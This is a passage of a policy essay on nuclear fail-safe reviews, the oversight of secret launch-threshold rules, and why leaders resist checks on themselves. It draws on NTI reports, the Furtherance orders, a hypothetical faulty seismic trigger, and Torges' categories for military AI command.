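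The committee's one visible result came from its study of coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon went on to add these locks to its missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. Most of the committee's other findings are still classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of its recommendations officials ignored.

Congress ordered a second review in its defense authorization act for 2022. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed on it. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* explains that the act required the defense secretary to charter the review. This gave the secretary a large say in how their own department was examined. NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) had called for an independent review, directed by the president, with experts from government, science and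 private industry.

Two reviews in three decades is not a regular schedule, though the Pentagon has also held narrower ones. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) describes an internal and an independent review that the defense secretary ordered in 2014 after incidents involving the nuclear forces and their senior leaders. A faulty threshold rule may not prompt such a review, because it can sit in a safe for twenty years without causing an incident.

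A country can hold a fail-safe review without negotiating with anybody. NTI has run workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A review's value for threshold rules would depend on whether the reviewers could read the rules. A team that tested only the hardware could confirm that instructions would reach the missiles without delay, but fail to notice that an instruction was bad.

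### One faulty rule in two institutions

Suppose a leader approves a secret rule in 2030 that the missile force's commander must launch if seismic stations around the capital detect two nuclear explosions and the force can't reach the government for an hour. A station that goes silent counts as having detected an explosion, because the drafters assume that a nearby blast would destroy it. In 2036 a contractor reroutes the stations' data and the government's emergency lines through the same telephone exchange. A fire in the exchange could then silence the stations and cut the emergency lines, meeting both conditions for launch.

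In the first design, the leader and the missile commander wrote the rule together and locked away the only two copies. The rule is always active and never expires. A new leader takes office in 2038 and hears about it in a ten-minute briefing from the commander, who says it has worked well for eight years. The contractor knows about the wiring but not the rule, and the commander does not know about the wiring. The leader could order someone to compare the wiring with the rule but has no reason to think of it. Everyone has done their job properly, but the fault will probably go unnoticed until the exchange burns down.

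The second design begins with the same text, but the cabinet approved it and must renew it every two years or it expires. Each new leader must sign it within 90 days, after a briefing from someone outside the missile force. Before each renewal, a small team of engineers who don't answer to the commander may read the rule and trace every signal it depends on. Four legislators learn in secret whether the tests took place and whether any serious fault remains.

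The engineers disconnect the launch circuits, switch off the exchange as an exercise, and see both conditions register as met. They tell the cabinet, which suspends the rule. The commander objects that stations near an explosion really will go silent, so the engineers suggest relying on more distant stations that would survive to report the explosion. If the cabinet put off the repair and switched the rule back on, the legislators would see the fault listed again and could question the defense minister or delay funding.

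Suppose the exchange fails for more than an hour on average once every 50 years, and the commander obeys the rule. If the fault lasts 15 years in the first design, the chance of a false launch is about 26 percent. If each review in the second design has a 70 percent chance of finding the fault, the fault lasts a little under two years on average, and the chance of a false launch is about 4 percent.

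Separate activation would help even more in this case. If the first country switched its rule on for only ten days a year, the chance of a false launch over 15 years would fall from 26 percent to less than 1 percent, even if nobody found a problem. Hackers or saboteurs could raise the risk again in a crisis.

The second design can still fail. If officials refuse to show the engineers the rule, the engineers will test the stations and the telephone lines separately, and both will pass. A cabinet may also renew the rule without reading it.

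The American orders code-named Furtherance went through something like the first design. The National Security Archive says Kennedy "tacitly reaffirmed" the version he inherited. When Johnson approved the update in 1964, he asked his national security adviser to check with the secretaries of state and defense that it reflected "our coordinated views". That was a review of a kind, but the order to attack both the Soviet Union and China apparently survived it. Burr adds that even people writing top-secret studies on weaknesses in nuclear command couldn't discuss the instructions, so they couldn't report this flaw.

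Clark Clifford became defense secretary in March 1968 and recommended changes that September. According to the National Security Archive's record of his meeting with Johnson, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders had all seen the changes beforehand, and every chief who spoke supported them. The fault had lasted for years even though nobody defended it. Clifford may have noticed it because he was new, but Burr finds no clear explanation for the timing.

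### Why leaders resist checks on themselves

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) offers an explanation for which safeguards governments adopt. Torges, of the research organization Forethought, is mainly concerned with armies of autonomous weapons, but he takes his categories from nuclear command. *Integrity of command* means that forces act only on genuine orders, which codes and locks help ensure. *Containment* limits the damage one compromised part can do. *Soundness of command* concerns whether a genuine order should be obeyed, and depends on a second approver or on subordinates who may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

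Integrity and containment protect a leader's control against hackers and mutineers, so leaders have good reason to fund them. Torges expects soundness to meet the most resistance because it restricts the leader, who usually has to agree to it. Coded locks, the best-documented result of the 1992 review, fit this pattern because they protect integrity, though the review's classified findings might not.

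Furtherance was a failure of soundness, because the orders would have been just as dangerous even if every message had been genuine and every commander loyal. Better codes would only have made it more certain that commanders carried out those orders. In the invented example, a cap on the number of missiles the rule could release would have limited the damage from the faulty exchange, but only somebody who questioned the rule could have removed the fault.

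Resistance to such questions extends down the ranks. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to command missile crews, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It had some reason to object, since crews who want to debate each order would make a poor deterrent. That reason is much weaker when the questions are about a rule and are asked in peacetime, when there is time to answer them.

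Leaders also have less principled reasons. A new leader who reads an inherited rule becomes answerable for it, so leaving it unread preserves some deniability. An autocrat who fears a coup won't want a committee to learn exactly what an officer needs to launch without him. An elected leader may worry that a rival will leak the rule during a campaign.

Leaders may be more willing to bind their successors than themselves. Johnson changed Furtherance three months before leaving office, when the new version was unlikely to constrain him. The constitutional amendment that limits American presidents to two terms exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. A law requiring a second signature on any threshold rule could likewise take effect only after the next election, so that neither party would know when passing it whose president it would restrain.

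### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy protects details an enemy could exploit, but officials tend to extend it to much else. The government released the record of Johnson's 1968 decision only in 2012, nine years after the National Security Archive requested it. Burr describes a related military cable from the same month whose opening paragraph dealt with presidential control of the main war plan. Reviewers released that paragraph in the 1990s, then blacked it out in a later release.

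Legislators who learn about a rule in secret can't ask an outside engineer whether the sensors make sense, or explain to voters why they are holding up a budget. If they do nothing, the public won't know that they had the chance to act. A few advisers of their own with security clearances, including people who understand AI, would help them judge what officials tell them.

An international code could encourage better practice. Crawford proposes fifteen rules, some of them existing legal duties and the rest recommended practice, and a body to monitor them. She expects governments to reject a treaty, so her code would be non-binding, like the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles. The Hague code has 144 subscribing states, including five with nuclear weapons. Other countries can often detect the missile launches it asks states to announce, but they cannot use radar to check whether a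 cabinet has reviewed a secret instruction.

Governments could publish how they make their rules without publishing the rules themselves. A government might disclose which offices must approve a rule, how often it must be renewed, whether a lawyer has examined it and when independent engineers last tested it. This would give an attacker little help in defeating the trigger, and it might make the rule more credible, since few governments would set up an elaborate review for something that didn't exist. Exact dates would be risky, because an enemy who read that a review was overdue might conclude that the rule had lapsed. An annual statement that all required reviews had taken place would avoid most of that danger, but if the government failed to issue one, an enemy might draw the same conclusion.
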